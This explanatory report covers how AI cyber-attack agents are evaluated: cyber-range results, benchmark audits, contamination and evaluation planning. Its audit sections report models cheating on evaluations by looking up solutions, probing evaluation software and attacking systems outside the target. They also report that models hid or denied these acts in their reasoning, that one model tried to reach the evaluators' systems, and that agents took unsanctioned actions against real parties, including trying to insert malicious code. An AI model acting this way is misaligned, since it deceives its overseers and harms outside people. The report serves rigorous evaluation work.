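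Cost per success depends on the mean cost of a run, which a few very long runs could raise well above the median. Costs varied widely. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Both figures are about a third of their medians. If the mean cost was close to the median, all 12 runs together cost about $2,000, probably much less than building the range.

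GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Dividing the median cost of $168 by this number gives roughly $2.30 per million tokens. The figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different runs. Help Net Security and Mathur don't give the token cap or the prices behind AISI's cost estimates.

The cap matters for interpreting both the successes and the failures. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have fitted within the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost the same on average as GPT-6.2 Astra's, its median run used about 187 million, and a cap of 100 million would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. AISI might then have reported that GPT-6 Astra was unreliable on this range. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also ambiguous without knowing whether its runs ended at the cap.

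AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, Engadget reports, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time AISI used it. The model succeeded in every run, whereas Mythos Preview, the first model to solve The Last Ones, did so in only a few of its runs in April. Because no model scored between GPT-5.6 Sol's zero and GPT-6 Astra's 100%, evaluators can't tell how gradually the underlying skills improved.

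### What made the test easier or harder

Some of AISI's caveats imply that the test is easier than a real attack, and others that it is harder. The table compares the test with an attack on a well-defended company by someone using a publicly available model.

| Condition of the test | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Easier | Public versions may refuse or block the attack |
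| Nobody monitored the network or responded | Easier | Nobody could lock the agent out |
| Some Windows protections were off | Easier | Login details may have been less well protected |
| The systems had no updates from September 2026 or later | Easier | Flaws fixed since then remained open |
| A router error exposed internal systems | Easier | The agent could skip part of the attack |
| The goal was narrow | Easier | The agent didn't need to steal data or keep its access |
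| The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear | There was less to search, but also less to exploit |
| The models had no internet access | Harder | They couldn't look up information or download tools |
| No human helped the agent | Harder | An expert could have corrected its mistakes |

Unlike the other conditions, the safeguards don't affect what the model is capable of. Turning them off is the right choice for measuring capability, and it prevents refusals like those that left GPT-5.6 Sol with a score of 9.4% on Cybench. But the success rate is then weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

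The router error has the most direct effect on what the result means. AISI had intended the agent to break into the company's outward-facing machines before it could reach the protected internal ones. According to Help Net Security, the error let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach internal services directly. The models still had no login details, but AISI acknowledges, in a passage Mathur quotes, that they effectively began from "a position of assumed compromise".

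Security testers often choose such a starting point deliberately, since a company may want to know how far an intruder could get after a first break-in. The runs are therefore still good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from inside, but not that they could have got in from outside. All 23 successes used the same faulty network, so their number doesn't make up for this.

The Windows protections were off because they depend on virtualization, which didn't work well inside a range that already runs on virtual machines. AISI would have to rerun the models with the protections on to measure their effect. The models might have found another route, as the Opus run in Mamun and colleagues' study did when it couldn't get the administrator's login details. They might also have needed many more tokens or failed.

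The absence of human defenders probably matters most when the results are applied to real networks. Suppose a company's security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the agent and shutting it out. The agent would then have a 57% chance of going undetected for the 5.3 hours of the fastest run, a 20% chance for 15.4 hours and a 1% chance for 42.6 hours. Both Astra models have a perfect record on the undefended range, but the faster one would be far more dangerous to this company. An agent that knew about the defenders might work more quietly and therefore more slowly, so its real chances of going undetected could be higher or lower.

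AISI notes that the fictional company was unusual in having no cloud services, which most organisations depend on for logins and security. It also had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which real attackers exploit. But a large network takes longer to explore and gives an agent more chances to lose track of what it has found. The test can't show which effect would be stronger.

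### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these advantages, AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", The Straits Times reports. AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could all improve the results. It also saw behaviour that had not appeared on its earlier ranges: the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI concludes that the models' capabilities probably exceed what it measured.

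This is a sound argument about the models' general capability. A success rate of 100% can't rise, so the range can't measure ability beyond what is needed to solve it. With more support, the same models might solve Zero Energy faster or solve a harder range that they would otherwise fail.

The models might succeed less than 100% of the time against hardened companies, because correcting the router, turning on the missing protections and adding a security team could each lower the rate. No published run shows by how much. Calling the result a "floor" is therefore accurate for what the models can do under these conditions, but misleading for their success rate on a real network.

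In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, similarly says that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thinks the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of British company networks on their own. That estimate relies on the NCSC's knowledge of how companies protect themselves, which tests on the range can't provide.

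AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside and one inside. If a model then succeeds from inside but not from outside, AISI will know that the model fails at the first break-in. AISI also expects to test models from other developers, which would show whether the result is specific to OpenAI's.

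## Audits: whether a result measures skill

Because of the router error, a success on Zero Energy doesn't show that a model could have broken in from outside. An audit looks for cases like this, where a score doesn't reflect the skill that evaluators want to measure. A run can be a false success because the agent took a forbidden shortcut, looked up a published solution or passed a faulty grader. It can be a false failure because the task was broken, the model refused it or the infrastructure failed.

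### Errors in both directions

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a valid result. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill in question. Outcome validity means the grader reports a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The paper turns these conditions into a checklist and applies it to ten popular agent benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

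Some of the errors were large. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because the requests in those tasks are impossible to fulfill and the grader only checks that the agent has changed nothing. On OSWorld, a test of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is the most that repairs could add, since about 28% of the tasks were broken.

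False successes and false failures can also cancel out. Suppose an agent has the skill for 40 of 100 tasks, but it fails 4 of those because they are broken and passes 3 of the other 60 through a loophole. It scores 39%, close to the 40% it has the skill for, even though seven results are wrong.

### Faulty graders in CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench has 40 tasks in which agents attack web applications with real, publicly known flaws. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe the faults they fixed in their own benchmark after applying the checklist. One grader searched the database log for a certain command but didn't check whether the database had executed it. Another counted any visit to a forbidden server, even if the agent had made the visit directly instead of getting the web application to make it. The researchers noticed the second fault because an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak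 model, kept succeeding at one of the more complex tasks.

After the repairs, success rates fell by up to 32.5 percentage points for the first type of attack and up to 10 points for the second. The checklist paper rounds the larger figure to 33% and presents it as the overestimate for CVE-Bench, but the first repair affected only nine of the 40 tasks, so it could lower the overall score by at most 22.5 points. If 32.5 points is the drop on those nine tasks, the overall score fell by about 7 points.

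Scores from before the repairs are still cited. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 on 34 tasks from version 1.0. That score may therefore include false successes, and it isn't comparable with scores on version 2.1, which changed one of the goals that count as a successful attack.

Graders of defensive work have to distinguish real repairs from those that only pass the tests. *CWE-bench* (2026), in which agents find and repair flaws in real software, used model judges and human reviewers to refine each grader, with the aim of rejecting incomplete repairs and fixes that a model had memorised.

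### AISI's audit of July 2026

Even a sound grader only checks whether the agent has the flag, not how the agent got it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* therefore examines the runs. AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that serves to reach the goal by an unintended route. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. AISI hadn't prompted any of the models to cheat.

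An automated monitor, itself a language model, read each run's reasoning and actions and flagged attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI shows the rates in charts, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
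| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

All five rates are consistent with 475 runs per model, which would be five runs of each of the 95 tasks in AISI's suite. If so, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably too large to be chance, but the differences between the three GPT models could be. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of attempts, and suspects that the details of the model's training matter more.

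These rates don't mean that 8% to 14% of AISI's results are false successes, since many attempts fail. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to its knowledge no undetected shortcut has inflated them, though reviewers could miss a shortcut they don't recognise.

AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may miss attempts. It estimated how many the monitor misses by running it on attempts that people had identified, but didn't publish the result. That estimate may be too low, because the test excludes attempts that people overlooked.

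False alarms raise the reported rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the runs with an attempt and wrongly flags 3% of the others would report a rate of 7.8% when the true rate is about 6.2%. The published rates are therefore lower bounds only if the monitor misses more runs than it wrongly flags. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms but does not report how many remain.

Asking the models was not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

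The reasoning that models write before they act was not enough either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the flagged cases, because it decides for each action whether to reason. In 40% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action. AISI also saw models consider whether an action would break the rules and then take it anyway.

### Counting attempts or successes

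In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI published the results of a search through the centre's old transcripts for shortcuts that had worked. Models flagged possible cases, and people confirmed every case reported. Hamin and Edelman define a shortcut by what the evaluator intended to measure, so the definition includes unintended solutions that break no stated rule.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes another search, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which covered successful Cybench runs. The results of the three audits look very different:

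| Audit | Tasks | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own capture-the-flag tasks | Runs with an attempt, as a share of all runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| CAISI | Cybench | Successful shortcuts, as a share of all runs | 0.3% |
| CAISI | Internal version of CVE-Bench | Successful shortcuts, as a share of all runs | 4.8% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | Cybench | Successful shortcuts, as a share of successful runs | 3.4% (16 of 464) |

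False successes seem to have a small average effect on Cybench scores. If 3.4% of a model's successes were false, a score of 60% would drop to 58%. But the average rate over many models can be low even if one model has a high rate. CAISI found four successful shortcuts on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 0.2% of runs passed the tests without a real fix. All five cases came from o4-mini, so the rate for that model was 1%.

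Shortcuts can also cluster on particular tasks. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, several models produced the required effect on the target server without using the intended flaw. If all these cases came from three of the 15 tasks, and each task had the same number of runs, about a quarter of the runs on those three were false successes.

Attempts were much more common than successes in CAISI's transcripts. Every model tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag, for example, and no guess was right. *Every Model Cheats* argues for a broader count that includes failed attempts and searches whose wording shows that the agent was looking for the solution. Only successful shortcuts inflate a score, so CAISI's count is better for correcting results. Failed attempts matter more for judging how an agent might behave in use, or how securely evaluators need to isolate it.

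Unclear rules also affect the count. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt forbade agents to use any outside information, although CAISI considered downloading the target's source code legitimate. The new prompt allows this but forbids looking up details of the flaw, and it counts causing the required effect by other means as a failure. An ambiguous rule puts a cautious model at a disadvantage because it may avoid a method that an equally skilled model uses.

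### Three time horizons for one model

After finding the shortcuts, evaluators still have to decide how to score those runs. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Scoring of runs with a detected attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
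|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs.

Suppose an agent attempts long tasks 100 times, succeeding legitimately in 30 runs, taking a shortcut in 20 and failing in the other 50. Its success rate is 30% if evaluators count the shortcuts as failures, 37.5% if they discard those runs and 50% if they count them as successes. Because success rates usually fall only gradually as tasks get longer, a change of this size can greatly shift the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

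Each method relies on a doubtful assumption. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, when it might have. Counting them as successes credits the agent with a skill it didn't show. Discarding them can remove the most useful tasks, so it isn't necessarily neutral. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them left METR with no data on several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Shortcuts that METR didn't detect still count as successes under all three methods, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

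A better solution is to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, because only new runs can show whether the agent has the skill. If that isn't possible, publishing all three figures at least shows how much the result depends on the scoring.

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

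### Old challenges and live competitions

Even without internet access, an agent can also succeed because its model saw the solution during training. This is called contamination, and it is harder to detect than a forbidden shortcut because recalling an answer may leave no trace in the transcript.

Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to test agents on challenges that no model could have seen. It enters agents in live capture-the-flag competitions, before anyone has published solutions. All the agents share one team account, but each sees only its own progress. CTFusion sends the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later answers itself, so that the agents have little effect on the competition.

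The researchers ran three models in two scaffolds at five competitions in 2025, and compared the results with those on NYU CTF Bench, whose challenges date from 2017 to 2023. The table shows the share of challenges solved within three attempts, averaged over both scaffolds:

| Model | Live challenges | NYU CTF Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.1% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.1% | 11.4% |

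Every model did more than twice as well on the old challenges, many of which have public solutions, than on the new ones. Contamination would explain this, but so would easier tasks. Lee and colleagues consider the two sets broadly comparable in difficulty, based on ratings from CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions. But those ratings cover whole competitions, not individual challenges, and the researchers say they can't separate the two causes.

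Lee and colleagues also told the agent to rely only on its own reasoning and not on anything it had learned about the challenge. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the D-CIPHER scaffold, the combined success rate on NYU CTF Bench fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. They take this as a sign of contamination, but the evidence is weak. The difference is 14 successes out of 360, which could be chance. The instruction also told the agent not to use "any pre-trained knowledge", which may have discouraged it from applying ordinary security knowledge. The drop could also be an effect of changing the prompt at all, since an unrelated sentence in the prompt changed the success rate of Nabi and colleagues' agent by 7 points.

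The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges, so old challenges may still be useful for comparing models, even if the scores are too high. With only three models, the matching order could easily be a coincidence.

Each live competition takes place only once, so Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat the runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Researchers also can't test a model released a year later under the same conditions, because the solutions will be public by then. Lee and colleagues recommend relying mainly on live competitions, with fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence. That makes sense for estimating skill at a given moment, but tracking progress over several years requires tasks that stay the same. Private tasks can serve this purpose as long as their solutions don't leak.

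### Broken tasks and refusals

While preparing this comparison, Lee and colleagues found that 26 of the 206 NYU CTF Bench challenges they considered (13%) had defects. Nine lacked files needed to build the environment, seven had inconsistent local setups, five were incomplete and five were misclassified.

The checklist by Zhu and colleagues recommends using an automatic solver to prove that each task can be completed, and investigating unexpected results. If agents consistently fail an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut. Some faults appear only occasionally. In CVE-Bench, the result could depend on whether the web application or the grader started first, which Zhu and colleagues fixed in version 2.0. Such a fault can make a reliable agent look inconsistent, and extra runs won't reveal the cause unless someone examines the logs.

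Broken tasks can also encourage forbidden shortcuts. AISI accidentally gave one model an unsolvable task. The model kept trying to get around the problem, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. A high rate of attempted shortcuts may therefore partly reflect the number of broken tasks in a suite.

Refusals cause a different kind of false failure, because the task works but the model doesn't try it. They should count as failures if evaluators want to know what an ordinary customer would get from the model, but not if they want to know what the model can do.

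Leaving out refusals can give a better estimate of skill. It would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's Cybench score from 9.4% to 100%, which is much closer to the 87.2% the model later achieved with verified access. But if a model refuses mainly the harder tasks, the remaining runs will overstate its skill.

A report should state how many runs ended in refusal, even if none did. For example, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says that the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model, didn't block the offensive tasks in a joint test by AISI and CAISI. Refusals therefore don't explain why it did worse than the leading US models.

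### Whether to allow internet access

Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate what an agent could do for them. In CAISI's evaluations, agents mostly used the internet to install software. They also read documentation and, for some cryptography tasks, searched a public database of factored numbers.

Agents can also look up the answers to public tasks. According to CAISI's *Background*, the evaluation company Scale AI found that scores on several benchmarks dropped by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosted many of the answers. The effect can be much larger if the agent's instructions encourage searching. Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER and had it begin each task with a search, as human competitors often do. Its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%.

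That increase amounts to about 62 more solved challenges across the three models. In the logs, the researchers found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from a public source and 8 in which it used a published solution. Copied flags could therefore account for the entire gain, although the agent might have solved some of those challenges without copying.

Internet access also lets agents cause harm outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in July 2026 agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

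CAISI runs coding evaluations offline but lets agents in cybersecurity evaluations install packages and visit approved sites. This compromise keeps most of the legitimate uses of internet access, though evaluators still have to check what the packages contain. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, the agent installed the public software package for NYU CTF Bench, which included the flags.

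## The limitations an evaluation plan should state

Evaluators know most of a test's limits before the first run, because they have chosen the token cap, the scaffold and the tasks, and they know whether anyone will defend the network. If they write these limits into the plan, they have to decide what a high or low score will mean before they see it.

If a laboratory caps its runs at 10 million tokens and a model scores 8%, the developer may conclude that the model lacks the skill, while a critic may blame the cap. The result fits both explanations. A plan that already requires a second round with a larger budget after any score below 10% would prevent much of this disagreement.

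*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this kind of commitment preregistration. The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. Under the paper's definition, evaluators write and approve the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start work on the model. The draft reports matter most because evaluators have to write one conclusion for a low score and another for a high one.

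### Known limits and later faults

An evaluation plan can describe design limits, which are conditions the evaluators chose or accepted, such as the absence of defenders on Zero Energy. It can't list unintended faults, such as the router error on the same range, but it can state what the evaluators will do when they find one.

The Network asks evaluators to document each fault, assess whether to rerun the affected parts and record any changes they make. Evaluators therefore decide whether to rerun after they have seen the scores, when they may look harder for faults in disappointing runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, and the evaluators repeat only the failures because they suspect an unreliable server. Even if the server was fine, the score will rise to about 51%, because each failed run gets a second attempt.

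A fair rule must therefore not depend on a run's outcome. McFadyen and colleagues set a 90-minute limit on each call to a model and reran every run in which a call hit that limit. The same principle works for a broken task. The evaluators repair it and repeat all its runs for every model, including the successful ones. If they can't repair it, they drop it for every model and publish the score with and without it.

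### What published guidance asks for

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability over a range of budgets and, where possible, separate gains in reach, reliability and efficiency. They also recommend that evaluators document and justify choices such as the number of submissions and the feedback, and keep the protocol and the range of budgets the same for comparisons over time.

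The US guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which CAISI belongs. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST released an initial public draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers language models and agents, and addresses objectives, then running the evaluation, then analysis and reporting. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for qualified claims that don't go beyond what the benchmark measures. The draft also treats internet access as an especially important choice.

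The Network's guidance followed in July 2026 and builds on the NIST draft. It covers elicitation (getting a model to show what it can do) in more detail. Under the guidance, evaluators should also keep full logs, report uncertainty and justify their choice to have the model's safeguards on or off.

All three recommend that evaluators document the protocol and fit it to the purpose of the test. But the agreement between NIST and the Network is weak evidence that the advice is right, because the two are not independent. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that an earlier list of practices from the Network reflected CAISI's work, including the draft.

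The sources differ most on budgets. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report results as a curve across budgets. The Network asks evaluators to report the reasoning effort and warns that the number of attempts affects results, but for larger token budgets it mainly refers readers to AISI's March post. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article on the NIST draft, gives 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed agent budget. That limit would probably end many runs too early on expert-level cybersecurity tasks. Even AISI's low cap is five times as large, although the two figures may count tokens differently.

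They also differ on how uniformly to test models. McFadyen and colleagues want a shared protocol for tracking trends. The Network wants identical scoring but allows different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Both approaches are reasonable for their purpose, but a protocol that treats every model identically may suit one model badly, so the plan has to state which purpose it serves.

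The largest gap is that the Network excludes agent evaluations, along with the interpretation of results and studies of how much AI helps human users. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for guidance on scaffolds, sandboxes and reliability. McFadyen and colleagues cover agents, but their recommendations concern computation and protocol, not defenders or starting access. The NIST draft's practice on qualified claims comes closest to addressing what a score doesn't show.

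In August 2026, NIST followed with a second draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. This approach suits cybersecurity agents because the important limits depend on who might use the agent and against what target.

### Limits in how the agent runs

Most limitations make the score either too low or too high for a particular conclusion. The direction matters because a limitation that can only lower the score doesn't weaken a high one. If an agent succeeds in 80% of its runs with a small budget, the small budget is no reason to doubt the result. Likewise, the absence of defenders can't explain why an agent failed, because it only makes the task easier.

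A token cap makes the score too low as a measure of what a well-funded attacker could do. To estimate by how much, evaluators can take a random sample of the runs that reached the cap and rerun them with a cap five times as high. They should count successes that come before the old cap separately, because these may be due only to the second try.

The plan also has to list every other stopping rule. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when a judge model found three consecutive answers equivalent. On TerminalBench, when the agent was told whether its answers were right, this rule ended 61% of the failed runs and the token cap ended the rest, so a larger token budget alone would not have changed most of the failures.

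Using only one scaffold usually makes the score too low, because another scaffold might suit the model better. Running a quarter of the tasks in a second scaffold gives a rough estimate of the difference. Evaluators should also record how long they spent on elicitation and which settings they discarded. With open-weight models, they need to check that the provider's version works properly. The Network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores.

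Tuning prompts too much on the tasks used for the reported score can inflate it. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the final result. A suite of 40 tasks would have only 8 to 12 left for the final score. With the variances assumed earlier, splitting the 71 tasks this way would increase the margin of error for similar tasks from about 13 points to between 23 and 29. An evaluator with a small private suite would do better to tune on public tasks and keep all the private ones for the final score.

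Feedback makes the score too high if a real user couldn't provide it. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code. Evaluators can estimate its effect from the logs by scoring only the first answer in each run, before any feedback. A separate set of runs without feedback is a better check, because an agent may take less care with its first answer when more attempts are allowed, and the logs may then underestimate what it could do without feedback.

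Testing a model with its safeguards on underestimates its skill, but turning them off overestimates what an ordinary customer could get from it. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards. A university that tests the public model of the same name may therefore get a much lower score. Evaluators can measure the difference by running some tasks with and without safeguards, or by counting refusals if the model refuses openly.

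Models may also behave differently when they notice that they are being tested, and it is unknown whether this makes the results too high or too low. The Network asks evaluators to report any remarks in the transcripts that suggest a model noticed the test, but warns that the absence of such remarks doesn't prove the model was unaware.

### Limits in the tasks

With few tasks or runs, chance can raise or lower the score. The plan should state whether its confidence interval applies only to the tasks tested or to similar tasks in general. Executive Gov reports that another NIST publication, AI 800-3, makes the same distinction and notes that the two cases need different calculations.

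An interval for the average doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend repeating runs and reporting the variation on each task. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that consistency and other kinds of reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Agents that coped with technical faults could still fail when the same instruction was worded differently. Repeating a few tasks with reworded instructions would show how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt.

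Contamination makes the score too high. Hamin and Edelman use the term solution contamination for cases in which an agent solves a task with information that it wouldn't have in the setting the test imitates. By this definition, an agent can usually read a program's manual legitimately, but not a walkthrough of the task. To detect answers learned in training, evaluators can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the task files and later check whether a model can reproduce it. According to DCOD, the NIST draft recommends this method. But a canary string shows only that the files were in the model's training data, not how much they raised its score. Evaluators can estimate the increase by comparing scores on public tasks with scores on unpublished tasks of similar difficulty.

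If an evaluation blocks internet access, its score underestimates what an attacker with access could do. Evaluators could measure by how much by allowing approved sites on some tasks, as CAISI does, and checking those transcripts for copied answers.

A score from a test without defenders overestimates how often the agent would succeed on a monitored network. Evaluators can get a rough estimate of the effect without building a defended range by installing ordinary detection tools, setting them to alert but not block, and recording when the first alert appears. If 8 of 10 runs succeed but only 2 finish before a security team could have responded to the first alert, the 80% success rate is a poor guide to performance on a monitored network. Measuring the effect directly requires runs against an active security team.

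Starting access also makes the score too high if it includes something a real attacker would first have to obtain, such as a login, the source code or a description of the flaw. Evaluators can check this by running some tasks both with and without that access, as AISI plans to do on Zero Energy.

A narrow goal can make a score too high or too low. Finding a flag is only part of an attack, so the score overstates how well the agent could carry out a whole one. But an agent that misses the flag may still have done something harmful that the grader doesn't count. Evaluators can add a few tasks with broader goals and have an expert read a sample of failed runs for harm the grader missed.

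Errors in human-time estimates carry over directly to time horizons, so if every estimate is twice the true time, the horizon will also be twice as long as it should be. The direction of the error depends on the source of the estimates. Cybench's times come from the fastest team on each task, so they would make a horizon too short. With a suite like AISI's, evaluators can recalculate the horizon using only the tasks that experts timed and see how much it changes.

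### Limits in how others use the result

A reported cost per success will usually overstate what later readers would pay, because prices for a given capability have tended to fall, although a provider can also raise its prices. This limitation is the easiest to correct, because anyone can recalculate the cost if evaluators publish their token counts and the date of the price list.

The hardest limitation to correct is the lack of evidence on how much an agent helps human attackers. A test of an agent working alone may underestimate the danger, because a person could correct the mistake that ended a run. It may also overestimate the danger, because a skilled attacker might have succeeded just as often without the agent.

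The Network describes a kind of study that could answer this question by comparing people who use the AI system with people who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search. Such studies are expensive. If 20% of people succeed without the system and 40% succeed with it, a study needs about 80 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most evaluators can't afford that for every model, so their plans should say that the score doesn't measure how much the system helps people.

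### A worked plan

A fictional laboratory has to decide whether a new model needs tests on a cyber range before release. It plans to use 40 capture-the-flag tasks, 20 of them unpublished, with five runs per task and a cap of 10 million tokens. It will test the public version of the model in one scaffold, with no internet access and no defenders. The agent may submit three answers per run and learns after each whether the answer was right.

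The table gives the limitations section of the plan. For each limit, the last column gives a conclusion that the laboratory may not draw.

| Limit | Statement in the plan | Conclusion ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Budget and stopping rule | Runs stop at 10 million tokens or after three wrong answers | After a low score: "More money would not help" |
| Scaffold and elicitation | One scaffold, tuned for two days on public tasks outside the suite | After a low score: "No agent using this model could solve these tasks" |
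| Safeguards | On, as in the public version | After a low score: "The model lacks the skill" |
| Internet access | None | After a low score: "Attackers who are online would do no better" |
| Feedback | The agent learns whether each answer is right | After a high score: "The agent knows when it has succeeded" |
| Contamination | The model may have seen solutions to the 20 public tasks | After a high score: "The agent worked out every solution" |
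| Defenders | None | After a high score: "The agent would succeed on a monitored network" |
| Starting access | The agent gets the target's address and, in 25 tasks, its source code | After a high score: "The agent could find its own way to a target" |
| Goal | Success means finding the flag | After a high score: "The agent could carry out a whole attack" |
| Tasks and runs | The expected margin is 4 points for these tasks and 13 for similar ones | After any score: "This model beats one that scored 5 points less" |
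| Human time | Experts timed 15 tasks and estimated the other 25 | After any score: an exact time horizon |
| Prices | The price list is from the first day of testing | After any score: "Attackers will pay this much next year" |
| Help to people | No human attackers took part | After any score: "The model does (or doesn't) make attackers more dangerous" |

The rest of the plan sets the rules for costs, failures and faults, and gives the draft conclusions.

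| Part of the plan | Rule or conclusion |
|---|---|
| Cost reporting | For every run, the laboratory publishes the output, uncached input and cached input tokens. It divides the cost of all runs by the number of successes, both overall and per task, and reports staff hours separately. For unsolved tasks, it gives the amount spent. |
| Failure analysis | The laboratory reports why each failed run stopped. Two people independently code 40 failed runs chosen at random. The laboratory also picks 20 runs at random from those that reached the cap and repeats them with 50 million tokens. |
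| Shortcuts | A person reads every successful run. Runs with a forbidden shortcut count as failures, and the laboratory also publishes the score with them counted as successes. |
| Faults | The laboratory repairs a faulty task and repeats all its runs, whatever their results. |
| Conclusion after a low score (under 10%) | "With 10 million tokens, this scaffold and its safeguards on, the model rarely solved these tasks." The laboratory repeats the test with the safeguards off and 50 million tokens before it decides to skip the range. |
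| Conclusion after a high score (over 50%) | "Without human help, the agent succeeded in most runs on these undefended targets." The model goes on to the range. |

If the agent scores between 10% and 50%, the laboratory reports the rate and still tests the agent on the range, because wrongly skipping that test would be riskier than running it unnecessarily.

Suppose the model succeeds in 12 of its 200 runs, or 6%, and 110 of the 188 failures reached the token cap. Without the cap, the success rate could have been anywhere from 6% to 61%. The 20 repeated runs narrow this range. One succeeds within the old cap of 10 million tokens, so it isn't evidence that the cap was too low, but four of the other 19 succeed after passing it. If the same share of all 110 capped runs had succeeded with 50 million tokens, the overall rate would have been about 18%. The 95% interval is roughly 9% to 31%, counting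 only the uncertainty from the small number of repeats.

The low score was therefore partly due to the cap. At AISI's average of $10 per run, finding this out would cost the laboratory about $200.

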